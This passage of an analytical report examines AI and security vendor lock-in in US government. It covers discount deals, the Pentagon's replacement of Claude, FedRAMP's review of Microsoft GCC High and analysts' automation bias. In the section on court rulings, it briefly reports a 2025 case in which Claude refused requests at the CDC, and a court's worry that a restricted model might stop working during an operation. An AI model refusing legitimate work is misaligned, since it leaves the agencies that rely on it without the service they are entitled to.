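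Unlike the White House Offer, these deals let agencies try several rival products at once. Tillipman thought this advantage would not be enough, arguing in a paper quoted by FedScoop that the low price made the deals seem safe, while the full costs and the loss of bargaining power would "arrive later". On this view, agencies might not be technically tied to one product, but their staff would form habits around AI tools that would be hard to give up.

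The discounts began to run out in September 2026. OpenAI replaced its $1 deal with half-price billing by use, which lasts until the end of 2028. The new deal requires no minimum spending and is open to state and local governments (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Anthropic extended its deal by a month, then moved to billing by use at a 40 per cent discount. Google has kept its price of 47 cents per agency through two extensions, most recently to 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). GSA's own AI platform, USAi, also stopped being free (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*).

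Billing by use could raise costs sharply. If each of an agency's 10,000 employees used ChatGPT enough to cost $20 a month at list price, the half-price bill would be $1.2 million a year, compared with $1 under the old deal. An agency whose staff barely use the tool would pay very little, which is a fair argument for the new system. But bills are hard to predict. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that vendors don't clearly explain how they count and charge for use. An analyst at another firm, Forrester, said a few heavy users can account for much of the cost.

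HHS's experience shows how complicated dependence on these tools can be. The department gave its staff ChatGPT in 2025 and added Claude in December, according to FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*. In March 2026, it turned Claude off because of the administration's dispute with Anthropic. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude* quotes an employee of the Food and Drug Administration, part of HHS, as saying the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts".

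By October, HHS was using Claude again and planned to award Anthropic a new contract without competition. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) reported that HHS considered Claude the only tool that could meet its needs. Those needs included chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis, which other companies' models also offer. Tillipman read the notice as an admission of dependence and said that avoiding the trouble of switching was not a normal reason to skip competition.

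HHS called the contract temporary and said it would later hold a competition and choose several vendors. It had also turned Claude off in March, so it had not lost control of the product. The episode is better evidence of lock-in than of capture, and it concerns an office assistant. A security product would be harder to turn off for a few months, because attackers would not stop in the meantime.

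### Anthropic's offer to the states

In June 2026, Anthropic offered state, local, tribal and territorial governments $15 million in credits for using its AI to improve their cyber defences. Smaller governments could apply for up to $100,000 each. GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026) reports that the group was limited to 100 members and describes the offer as a chance to try Mythos, Anthropic's powerful model for finding flaws.

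StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* is more detailed and contradicts GovTech about which models the credits cover. It reports that the credits pay for models Anthropic already sells to the public, and that Anthropic keeps the programme separate from Project Glasswing, its scheme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos. The states were therefore probably getting free use of ordinary products, along with weekly training and support from Anthropic's experts.

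The offer came at a good time for the states, which had lost federal cybersecurity grants and services. California and Texas joined at the start, and more than half of the states had taken part by October, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026). Anthropic says one state's security team used its products to find more than 40 vulnerabilities within hours. It also quotes an unnamed state official whose team responded to a ransomware attack in eight minutes instead of the usual two or three days. Anthropic chose these examples, and it has not said how often the tools missed something or raised a false alarm.

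A state that uses up its credits can continue as a paying customer. Since October, states have been able to get the same 40 per cent discount as federal agencies, with no minimum spending. A state that has only used Claude to search its software for flaws should be able to leave fairly easily, because it can stop after any search and keep the repairs. Leaving would be harder if its security team handled every alert with Anthropic's workflow templates, which are part of the offer.

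States also have alternatives. In September the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, launched a cyber defence pilot with OpenAI for state and local governments (StateScoop, *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot*, 2026). OpenAI's new federal deal includes some half-price access to Daybreak, its cybersecurity platform. A state that tried both companies' tools on the same systems would learn much more than one that took the first free offer.

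The practical help resembles that of Microsoft's consultants. Anthropic (2026) went further in October by launching a programme that provides on-site engineers to people who defend power grids, water systems and transport networks. Many of their organisations are short of skilled staff, so the engineers may do a lot of good. But if they also build systems the staff later rely on, an organisation could struggle after the engineers leave.

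### When the vendor chooses the customer

Anthropic gave selected partners a preview of Mythos in April 2026 but kept it from the public because of the risk of misuse, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, CAL-CSIC. A state that issued an ordinary tender that spring for a tool to match Mythos would have achieved little, because Anthropic might have been the only company able to supply one, and it could still have refused.

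Access was uneven even within the federal government. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that CISA, which helps protect civilian agencies' networks, did not have Mythos. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was already using it despite the department's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model, and the reason for the delay is unclear. Staff cuts and turmoil at CISA may have contributed as much as any decision by the company. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that CISA received full access in June, but that the White House had not yet set clear limits on how the agency could use the model.

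The security case for restricting access is strong. A model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, who need only one that nobody has repaired. Anthropic says it wanted trusted defenders to find and fix the flaws before anyone could exploit them. When it added about 150 organisations to the project, it chose ones where a breach of their software would be catastrophic. Cybersecurity Dive reported that, for most partners, Anthropic estimated a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* says partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the time of the expansion. A state with no access still benefits when the maker of its operating system repairs one of these flaws.

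Restricted access can still affect which products a government buys, because a security company with early access can improve its product before its competitors do. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic made the cyber abilities of a newer model, Mythos 5, available through its security partners' products. Anthropic also expanded a programme that verifies individual defenders, so buying from a partner was not the only way to get access. But a state choosing between two EDR products might reasonably prefer the one that includes Mythos 5, and it would then depend on both the security company and Anthropic.

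Anthropic expected other AI companies to have models comparable to Mythos within six to twelve months, so a government may lack alternatives to any one model only briefly. The lack of choice could last much longer if developers release each new generation to selected partners first, because a government that always wants the strongest defence would have to keep buying before rivals catch up.

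## Why does leaving get harder each year?

A security product usually costs more to replace in its fifth year than in its first. By then staff know how to use it, other systems exchange data with it, and it holds years of records in its own format. Economists have explained how a buyer in this position can overpay without making a careless decision. Their work is mostly about other markets, but it applies to security fairly easily.

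### How early purchases shape later ones

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled a market with increasing returns to adoption, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies. Some prefer the first and some the second, but all also care how many people already use each one.

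Suppose state agencies value product A two points more than product B, and counties value B two points more than A. Each new user adds a tenth of a point to a product's value for everybody, because users share detection rules and help each other. Once A is more than 20 users ahead, its larger following outweighs the counties' preference for B, so everyone chooses A from then on and its lead keeps growing. If a few more counties had happened to buy first, B might have won. In Arthur's model, the winner may even be the product that serves everyone worse in the long run.

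Security products have increasing returns. A vendor with many customers sees many attacks, and can use what it learns from an attack on one customer to protect the others. A state can also hire analysts more easily if it uses a popular product, because more of them already know it from earlier jobs.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, objected that an inferior product's success is a market failure only if people could have known about a better one and adopting it would have been worth the cost. The owner of a better product also has a reason to win early buyers with low prices. Security vendors do this, as Microsoft did with its free upgrades, but giveaways favour the vendor with the most money, which may not have the best product.

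Switching costs can lock in a buyer even if nobody else uses the product. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), a review of the research, describes "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing, in which sellers offer new customers low prices because they expect to charge them more later. A buyer who anticipates this may lose nothing overall, since the early discount can offset the later mark-up. In a government, though, the officials who sign the first contract get the discount and their successors pay the mark-up. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that competition for new customers can adequately replace ordinary competition, but that switching costs more often weaken competition and help incumbents.

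Oliver Williamson called the change in the buyer's position a "fundamental transformation" in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). Many bidders compete for the first contract, but the winner then has knowledge and equipment suited to this one customer, which the losing bidders lack, so the next negotiation is effectively between two parties. Williamson had earlier studied a cable television franchise in Oakland, California. The city chose a company by competition, but when the company ran into delays and unexpected costs, the city renegotiated the terms instead of replacing the company.

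### When is switching worth the cost?

A buyer who cares only about money should switch if the savings, discounted to today's value, exceed the switching cost, *S*. If a rival would save the buyer *d* dollars a year for *T* years, and the discount rate is *r*, the buyer should switch when

*d* × [1 − (1 + *r*)^−*T*] / *r* > *S*

The fraction is the value today of receiving one dollar at the end of each year for *T* years. Over five years at a discount rate of 4 per cent, it is about $4.45.

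If switching vendors would cost a state $12 million, the incumbent can charge up to about $2.7 million a year more than an equally good rival before the state would gain by leaving (12 / 4.45 ≈ 2.7). If switching would cost $20 million, the incumbent can charge up to about $4.5 million a year more.

The switching cost tends to grow with use. If it is $2 million when the product is new and rises by $2 million a year, the vendor could charge a mark-up of about $450,000 at first, $2.7 million after five years and $4.5 million after nine. The state never decides to give the vendor this advantage, which grows simply because the state keeps using the product.

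Short budget periods make the problem worse. Some US states budget for two years at a time, and an official may have no way to count savings beyond that. Saving a dollar a year for two years is worth about $1.89 today, so with a switching cost of $12 million, the possible mark-up rises to about $6.4 million a year. An official acting in good faith could therefore refuse to spend $12 million to save $5 million a year, which is the correct choice under a two-year budget but a bad one for the state over five years.

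These figures are upper limits. A vendor may charge less because it doesn't know the state's switching cost, because the contract caps price rises, or because it fears losing a large customer. A rival can also pay some of the cost of moving. If it paid $5 million of the $12 million, the limit over five years would fall from $2.7 million to $1.6 million. But a vendor can also exploit lock-in without raising its price, such as by answering support calls more slowly or neglecting features the customer wants. The defence agencies that kept Microsoft's upgrades after the free period may have faced a similar calculation.

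### What makes a security product costly to replace?

The table splits the $12 million into invented but plausible parts. The last column applies if the state uses AI well during the move.

| Part of the switching cost | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Moving or preserving stored logs | $2.5 million | $2.0 million |
| Rewriting custom detection rules | $2.0 million | $0.8 million |
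| Rebuilding automated responses | $1.5 million | $0.7 million |
| Retraining staff | $1.0 million | $0.8 million |
| Reconnecting linked products | $2.0 million | $1.5 million |
| Running two products and covering gaps | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
| **Total** | **$12.0 million** | **$8.8 million** |

An intruder may have been in the network for months before anyone notices, and investigators then need to search logs from the whole period. A state that switches products therefore needs to keep its old logs readable, either by converting them to the new product's format or by continuing to pay for the old system.

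Detection rules and automated responses record much of what a security team has learned about its network. One rule might ignore a noisy but harmless program at the tax office, and another might raise an alert if anyone logs in to the prison system from abroad. Analysts write these rules in the product's own query language, so a new product usually can't run them.

Leaving is even harder when the security tool is linked to other products. The tool may take data from the email system, open a help desk ticket for each incident and disable accounts in the staff directory. If the vendor sells several of these products in a bundle, dropping one may also raise the price of the rest.

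The last part of the cost, the risk of an attack during the changeover, is the hardest to estimate. Two endpoint agents on the same computer can slow it down or interfere with each other, but removing the old one first leaves the computer exposed. If the changeover raises the chance of a serious attack by two percentage points, and such an attack would cost $50 million, switching carries an added expected cost of $1 million. The official who approved the switch would also get the blame for an attack during the changeover, whereas few people would blame an official for renewing.

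AI helps most with rules and automated responses, because they are a kind of code and language models translate code well. The state still has to test the results, because a badly translated rule might load without an error but never raise an alert. Analysts should replay records of past attacks through both products and compare what each one catches. AI does much less to reduce the danger of a gap, since somebody still has to install the new agent on every machine and watch for trouble. In the example, AI lowers the total to $8.8 million and the incumbent's possible mark-up over five years from $2.7 million to about $2.0 million.

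But an AI product can also make a vendor harder to leave. After three years of corrections from a state's analysts, it may have learned which alerts matter there, and a rival's product would have to learn this from scratch. The state could use those corrections to train the new product, but only if it has kept a copy or the vendor lets it export one. A team that is out of practice at doing the work by hand would also find every part of the move harder. So AI could make leaving easier or harder, depending largely on who holds the data.

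### Evidence on incumbents

In *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement?* (1993), Shane Greenstein found that federal agencies buying mainframe computers were more likely to choose a vendor they already used. This held even after he accounted for other reasons the agency and vendor might be a good match, such as the vendor's machines having always suited the agency's work. Compatibility with an agency's existing machines also affected its choice.

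This is good evidence that past purchases influence later ones, even under federal competition rules. It doesn't show that agencies overpaid, since keeping compatible machines also saved them from rewriting their software. Mainframes are an old technology, and the incumbent's advantage could be larger or smaller for a security product that runs on every laptop.

More recently, the US Government Accountability Office (2024), in *Cloud Computing*, asked six federal agencies about licences that restrict how customers can use software in the cloud. Officials at five of them described harmful effects, including higher costs and less choice of cloud provider, though six agencies are too few to show how common the problem is. Such a licence can make a vendor's software more expensive to run on a competitor's cloud, which raises the cost of leaving even when there is no technical obstacle.

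In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 per cent of customer spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched provider in a year. These figures include businesses as well as government, and customers may stay because they are satisfied. But the regulator also found technical and commercial barriers to switching. A state that keeps its security logs in one of these clouds could face the same barriers.

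### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon took about seven months to stop using an AI model that it had built into its classified systems. This is strong evidence that a government can leave a vendor even when leaving is difficult.

Claude was the first of the most advanced AI models to run on classified US government networks, through a partnership with Palantir and Amazon, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026). Military staff used Claude in Maven, Palantir's system for analysing intelligence. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

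That autumn, the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform. The department wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the talks in detail. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

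On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because declaring a supply chain risk implies that Claude is dangerous, while compelling its supply implies that it is essential. Hegseth also said that the department had many other vendors to choose from. The market did have many, but heise's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* reported that Claude had until then been the only AI service cleared for confidential work at the Pentagon.

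Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave departments that needed time six months to phase them out. Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. Days later, the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which put the deadline at the start of September. The trial court dates this order to 5 March and the appeals court to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

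### How long did the replacement take?

Some civilian agencies removed Claude quickly. The government's personnel office blocked access on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. These agencies mostly had to close a chat tool or block a website. But on 2 March the health department was telling its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", so it apparently hadn't made a full list of its dependencies beforehand.

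The military needed much longer. On 17 March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving away from the Anthropic products then in use in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). The department had just called Anthropic's product a threat to national security.

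Circlo reported an estimate by Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, that a replacement for Claude might need 12 to 18 months to be certified for classified networks. It also reported that staff had gone back to doing some of Claude's work by hand in Excel. Pentagon software developers were frustrated at losing Claude Code, which Palantir had also used to build Maven.

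By June, the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 31 August it added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, which already offered Google's Gemini, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

The department narrowly missed its deadline. On 10 September its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in a story Prensa Libre also ran as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026),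 a Korean summary of the BBC's report, put the delay at about two months and attributed it to the number of systems that contained Claude. But the deadline had passed only about five weeks before the BBC's report, so the delay was probably closer to one month. Saunders's estimate of at least a year was far too pessimistic.

Michael said the change had "been great" and that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had a strong reason to present the result as a success. An unnamed official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home. The official mainly blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, where users couldn't build agents or connect the tool to their email. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which model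 is better, but it suggests that Pentagon staff still lacked tools that a private customer could buy.

Michael also said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, whatever the merits of its dispute with Anthropic. If that model had fallen behind its rivals, the military would have been stuck with it.

### What did the courts decide?

Hegseth had declared Anthropic a risk under two laws, so the company fought two cases. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and one of the risk designations. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers, so it continued replacing Anthropic.

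On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The law at issue lets the department exclude a supplier when an adversary might sabotage a national security system. Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage one, and pointed out that officials kept negotiating with the company after calling it a threat. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

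The appeals court in Washington reached nearly the opposite result on 25 September, voting two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 supply chain law. The majority thought excluding Anthropic was reasonable after the company refused the department's terms, and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The judges in the majority were especially worried that an AI model with too many restrictions might stop working during a military operation.

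The two courts also considered different technical risks. In San Francisco, the government did not dispute that Anthropic had no way to reach, change or shut down a copy of Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. But a model's training can lead it to refuse a request without any action by its maker. This happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem.

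Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider the ruling. A week later, 17 former national security officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". They argued that the ruling would govern supply chain designations across the country, because Congress gave that court sole authority over such cases. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, since it had reversed similar rulings in favour of the executive three times since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

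A rehearing might change how far the government can go in penalising a supplier, but the Pentagon's right to stop buying Claude was never seriously in doubt. As *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out, customers and vendors can each refuse what the other asks for. A state that wanted to drop a security product could normally let the contract expire, without declaring the vendor a risk.

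### Why a small state might find it harder

The Pentagon's experience is hard to reconcile with a strong version of lock-in theory, in which a buyer facing a high switching cost stays. Hegseth wasn't trying to save money and was willing to accept disruption, so the switching cost didn't stop him. Rivals were also ready to take over, and the department had the staff to test them. The department was locked in to Claude for a time but not captured, because it could keep its installed copies running without Anthropic's help until it had replaced them.

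A state with an EDR product would probably not have that last advantage. An installed copy of Claude stays the same until somebody replaces it. A security product depends on its update channel, and often on the vendor's cloud service. If a dispute ended that service, the state's protection would start to weaken within days. The Pentagon could also let some staff try a new model while others kept using Claude, whereas a state would have to be much more careful about running two security agents on one machine.

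The federal government also had more power over its supplier than a state would. Trump threatened Anthropic with criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out. A governor has no equivalent of the Defense Production Act and would mostly have to rely on the contract. A state would also find it harder to afford the switch. If it spends $15 million a year on cybersecurity, a switching cost of $12 million is 80 per cent of its annual cybersecurity budget. The same sum is about 0.001 per cent of the Pentagon's budget of roughly a trillion dollars.

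Leaving would be easier for the state than for the Pentagon in some ways. The state has fewer machines, rarely needs clearance for classified networks, and can choose from several established EDR vendors, whereas the Pentagon had to get new models approved before it could use them for classified work. If the state began early, with a tested exit plan and a vendor still sending updates, it might well finish in less than seven months. It would be in a much worse position if it began listing its dependencies only after the order to leave, as the health department did.

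## Can a government check a product it depends on?

A state that depends too heavily on its vendor to leave has even more reason to check the vendor's product. But dependence can weaken the three things a proper check needs: access to the product's workings, staff who can judge what they see, and the freedom to reject the product if the results are bad.

A government can get access most easily before the sale, while it still has bargaining power, although a large customer may later learn a lot from years of work with the vendor's engineers. Governments may waste this early opportunity. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) argues that standard purchasing procedures examine cost, the vendor's stability and its performance on contracts, but not where an AI model's training data came from or how well the model resists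 attackers who try to fool it. The paper draws on earlier research and does not measure how many governments buy this way.

Skilled staff are scarce with or without AI. Salahuddin and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 66 per cent of SOC teams could not keep up with their alerts. Such a team has little time to test its own tools. If the product then takes over most of the alerts, the state may stop employing people who could do the work without it.

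Rejecting the product gets harder for a government as more agencies install it. A government can easily reject a product that runs on 50 test laptops. If the product runs on 40,000 computers, some of them in hospitals, officials who get a bad test result must choose between keeping a product they don't trust and accepting a long period of weaker protection.

### FedRAMP and Microsoft's government cloud

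The main US check on cloud services is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, which is part of GSA. The Obama administration created it in 2011 while urging agencies to rent computing from technology companies instead of running their own data centres. Until then, each agency had vetted cloud services for itself. FedRAMP was meant to review each service once, against a common standard, so that every agency could rely on the result. But its small staff fell behind, so many agencies did their own reviews and started using products before FedRAMP had reached a decision.

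The Justice Department did this in early 2020 with Microsoft's GCC High, a version of Office 365 for sensitive government data. GCC High is not a security product, but FedRAMP's review of it is the best-documented case of a government trying to check a product it already relied on. ProPublica reconstructed the review from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes, and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

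FedRAMP began its own review that April. It asked Microsoft for diagrams showing how data travels between servers and where Microsoft encrypts it along the way. Microsoft said this was too difficult for every service, so the reviewers suggested starting with email. Months later Microsoft sent a paper that described its encryption strategy but left out where the encryption and decryption happened. Members of the FedRAMP team said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail. John Bergin, who represented Microsoft in the talks, said something was always missing because FedRAMP had never set a standard for the diagrams.

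In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP's interim director ended the process and told Microsoft that it would have to start again. When the two sides met that December, Melinda Rogers sat beside Bergin and criticised FedRAMP's work. She had approved GCC High for the Justice Department and was by then the department's chief information officer. The department's position makes sense without any improper motive. Rogers would have taken the blame if hackers had broken into a product that FedRAMP had refused to authorise. The department would also have found GCC High costly to remove, and it considered the product better than the old government data centres. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025 and says this was unrelated to decisions about GCC High.

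A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in the summer of 2024 with a new team, which put aside the argument about diagrams and looked at other evidence. The team got through only Teams and Exchange Online, which handles email, out of the many services in GCC High, but it found fundamental problems in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them. Microsoft had also not supplied proper security documentation. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

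FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway, on 26 December 2024. The reviewers had noted that a refusal would affect several agencies already using the product, and judged that authorising it with conditions for continued oversight was "better value". In an attached report, FedRAMP listed the deficiencies, warned of unknown risks and urged agencies to study the evidence.

ProPublica concluded that FedRAMP approved Microsoft's GCC High largely because agencies across Washington were already using it. A ProPublica reporter later also attributed the approval to FedRAMP's lack of resources to continue the review. The long review helped Microsoft because GCC High meanwhile spread to more agencies and to defence contractors such as Boeing, and each new user made a refusal more disruptive.

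The reviewers found serious faults in the parts of GCC High they examined and could not assess the rest, so they did not prove that it was insecure. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation, has met the conditions and never received the team's harshest criticism. FedRAMP may also have been right that conditions would protect agencies better than a refusal they might have ignored. But a vendor has much less reason to answer awkward questions if it knows that the reviewer can't realistically reject its product.

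### Who does the checking?

FedRAMP leaves much of the detailed work to outside assessors, and each vendor hires and pays the firm that assesses its product. A former GSA official told ProPublica that this was like a restaurant hiring its own health inspector.

FedRAMP knew that a firm might hesitate to criticise a paying client, so it encouraged assessors to share their concerns in private. In 2020, according to a former reviewer, two firms that Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted that they could hardly get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Kratos still recommended GCC High. It told ProPublica that it would never approve a product it could not fully vet, and that Microsoft had submitted all the required diagrams. FedRAMP wanted Kratos to push harder, so it put the firm on a corrective plan, which could have led to the firm losing its accreditation.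 Assessors therefore face pressure from the government as well as from their clients.

GSA denies that the system creates "an inherent conflict of interest" for auditors who meet professional standards. It says assessors should formally record any problem they find so that the vendor can fix it. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, so the arrangement is not unusual. It works better when someone in government has the time and skill to question the assessor's report.

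The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, cut FedRAMP's staff to about two dozen and its budget to $10 million a year, the lowest in a decade. FedRAMP has still been approving products at a record pace. Former staff described the programme to ProPublica as little more than a rubber stamp.

GSA replies that FedRAMP has been through significant reforms and has stronger oversight than before. In a 2024 memorandum, the White House called for an expert programme that could test vendors' claims. GSA describes a narrower role for FedRAMP, which is to make sure agencies have enough information to judge the risk themselves. Many agencies lack the staff to do this, though the division of labour would otherwise be sensible. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office was still telling three agencies, including the State Department, to fully implement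 continuous monitoring of their cloud services (Edwards 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices*).

A faster process called FedRAMP 20x may help the remaining staff do more. Vendors now show their results on security indicators instead of describing their protections in prose. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, was the first to win full certification at the most common level under the new rules. Nearly 100 more products, or about four for each FedRAMP employee, have entered the process, including some from Anthropic and Cisco. Measured results are probably harder to exaggerate than written descriptions, but they cover only what somebody thought to measure.

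### The digital escorts

A government can also have the right document and miss what it means. The US Defense Department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft used foreign engineers, some of them in China, to maintain the department's cloud systems. To comply, it had Americans with security clearances, whom it called "digital escorts", supervise the engineers' sessions.

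Microsoft says it disclosed the practice and the government approved it. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that the company submitted in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through, under the heading "Escorted Access", Microsoft wrote that a screened operator would accompany any "non-screened personnel" who needed access. It did not mention that these people included foreigners working abroad, or that some escorts worked for a staffing company. The Defense Department's IT agency accepted the plan.

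When ProPublica revealed the arrangement in July 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth was outraged. John Sherman, the former chief information officer who had defended the department's choice of Microsoft's security upgrades, said he had not known about the escorts and called it a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor". A Justice Department official said that department, which also barred foreigners from maintaining its systems, learned of the practice from the same news report. Microsoft says it had told Justice officials before 2020. The company has since stopped using engineers in China for this work.

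The plan contained enough information for a careful reader to ask who the unscreened people were. But an official reading hundreds of pages about a product that the department already uses and has no plan to replace is likely to look for missing sections more than for surprising facts. Microsoft had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, its paid assessor, but not directly to federal officials.

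ProPublica found that the escorts often lacked the expertise to supervise engineers with far more advanced skills. An escort could watch an engineer type every command without knowing what the commands did. Microsoft says it trained the escorts and had other safeguards.

### Do analysts check the machine?

Security analysts who supervise an AI may also accept its output without enough checking. This tendency, called automation bias, affects even careful people. An analyst who has seen the AI get 200 alerts right in a row has good reason to expect it to get the next one right, and checking takes time away from other alerts.

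In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) asked participants in a simulated security operations center to judge a series of alerts with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. People who saw the AI give good advice early on often began to accept its advice almost automatically. They decided faster and disagreed with it less as the session went on. People who caught an early mistake kept checking and overruling the AI, even after its advice improved. Confident wording also made participants more likely to accept a recommendation.

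The experiment is suggestive at best. Malamas and Koutras describe the study without saying how many people took part, and not all of the participants were professional analysts. They also write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, which makes it hard to tell how some people had a worse start than others.

Analysts in a working SOC may be more careful. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork at a university, where two doctoral researchers worked as analysts and built an AI assistant to investigate alerts. Their colleagues could use it on real alerts during the last four months. The researchers argue that an analyst is unlikely to accept an AI's output without verifying it, because a person has to close each ticket and is responsible even if the AI was wrong. Responsibility may be a weaker safeguard for tired analysts on a night shift than for those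 in this SOC, who worked alongside the tool's makers and chose when to use it.

Accepting the AI's advice can also be the right decision. In a test with 148 security professionals, those using an AI assistant investigated alerts faster and more accurately than those working by hand, according to Help Net Security's *Your SOC is tired, AI isn't*. Dropzone, which sells such assistants, was behind the study. A state could reasonably adopt a tool with these results and still worry about cases where the tool is wrong and the analyst agrees with it.

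Many products address this worry by having a person approve what the AI proposes. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts and found that they had little enthusiasm for such arrangements, preferring to do a task entirely themselves or automate it completely. Analysts who dislike the approval role may perform it badly, for instance by approving everything the AI suggests, though the survey measured preferences, not behaviour.

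Practitioners who took part in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked over-reliance on language models as a greater danger than hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods the models sometimes produce. Most wanted to keep a person involved in decisions, but many were willing to adopt the models despite their doubts because they felt they had to keep up with attackers.

### Loss of skill

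Besides accounting for automation bias when analysts use the AI, a state needs to know how well they would work without it, because it may have to fall back on them in a dispute or an outage. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge warned that the first people to supervise an automated system rely on skills they gained by doing the job by hand, and that their successors may never learn those skills. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies the warning to security staff who lean on AI to test networks and analyse logs. The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence about security analysts.

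The nearest measured case comes from medicine. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. They looked only at examinations done without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of lost skill. It points out that the study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the drop.

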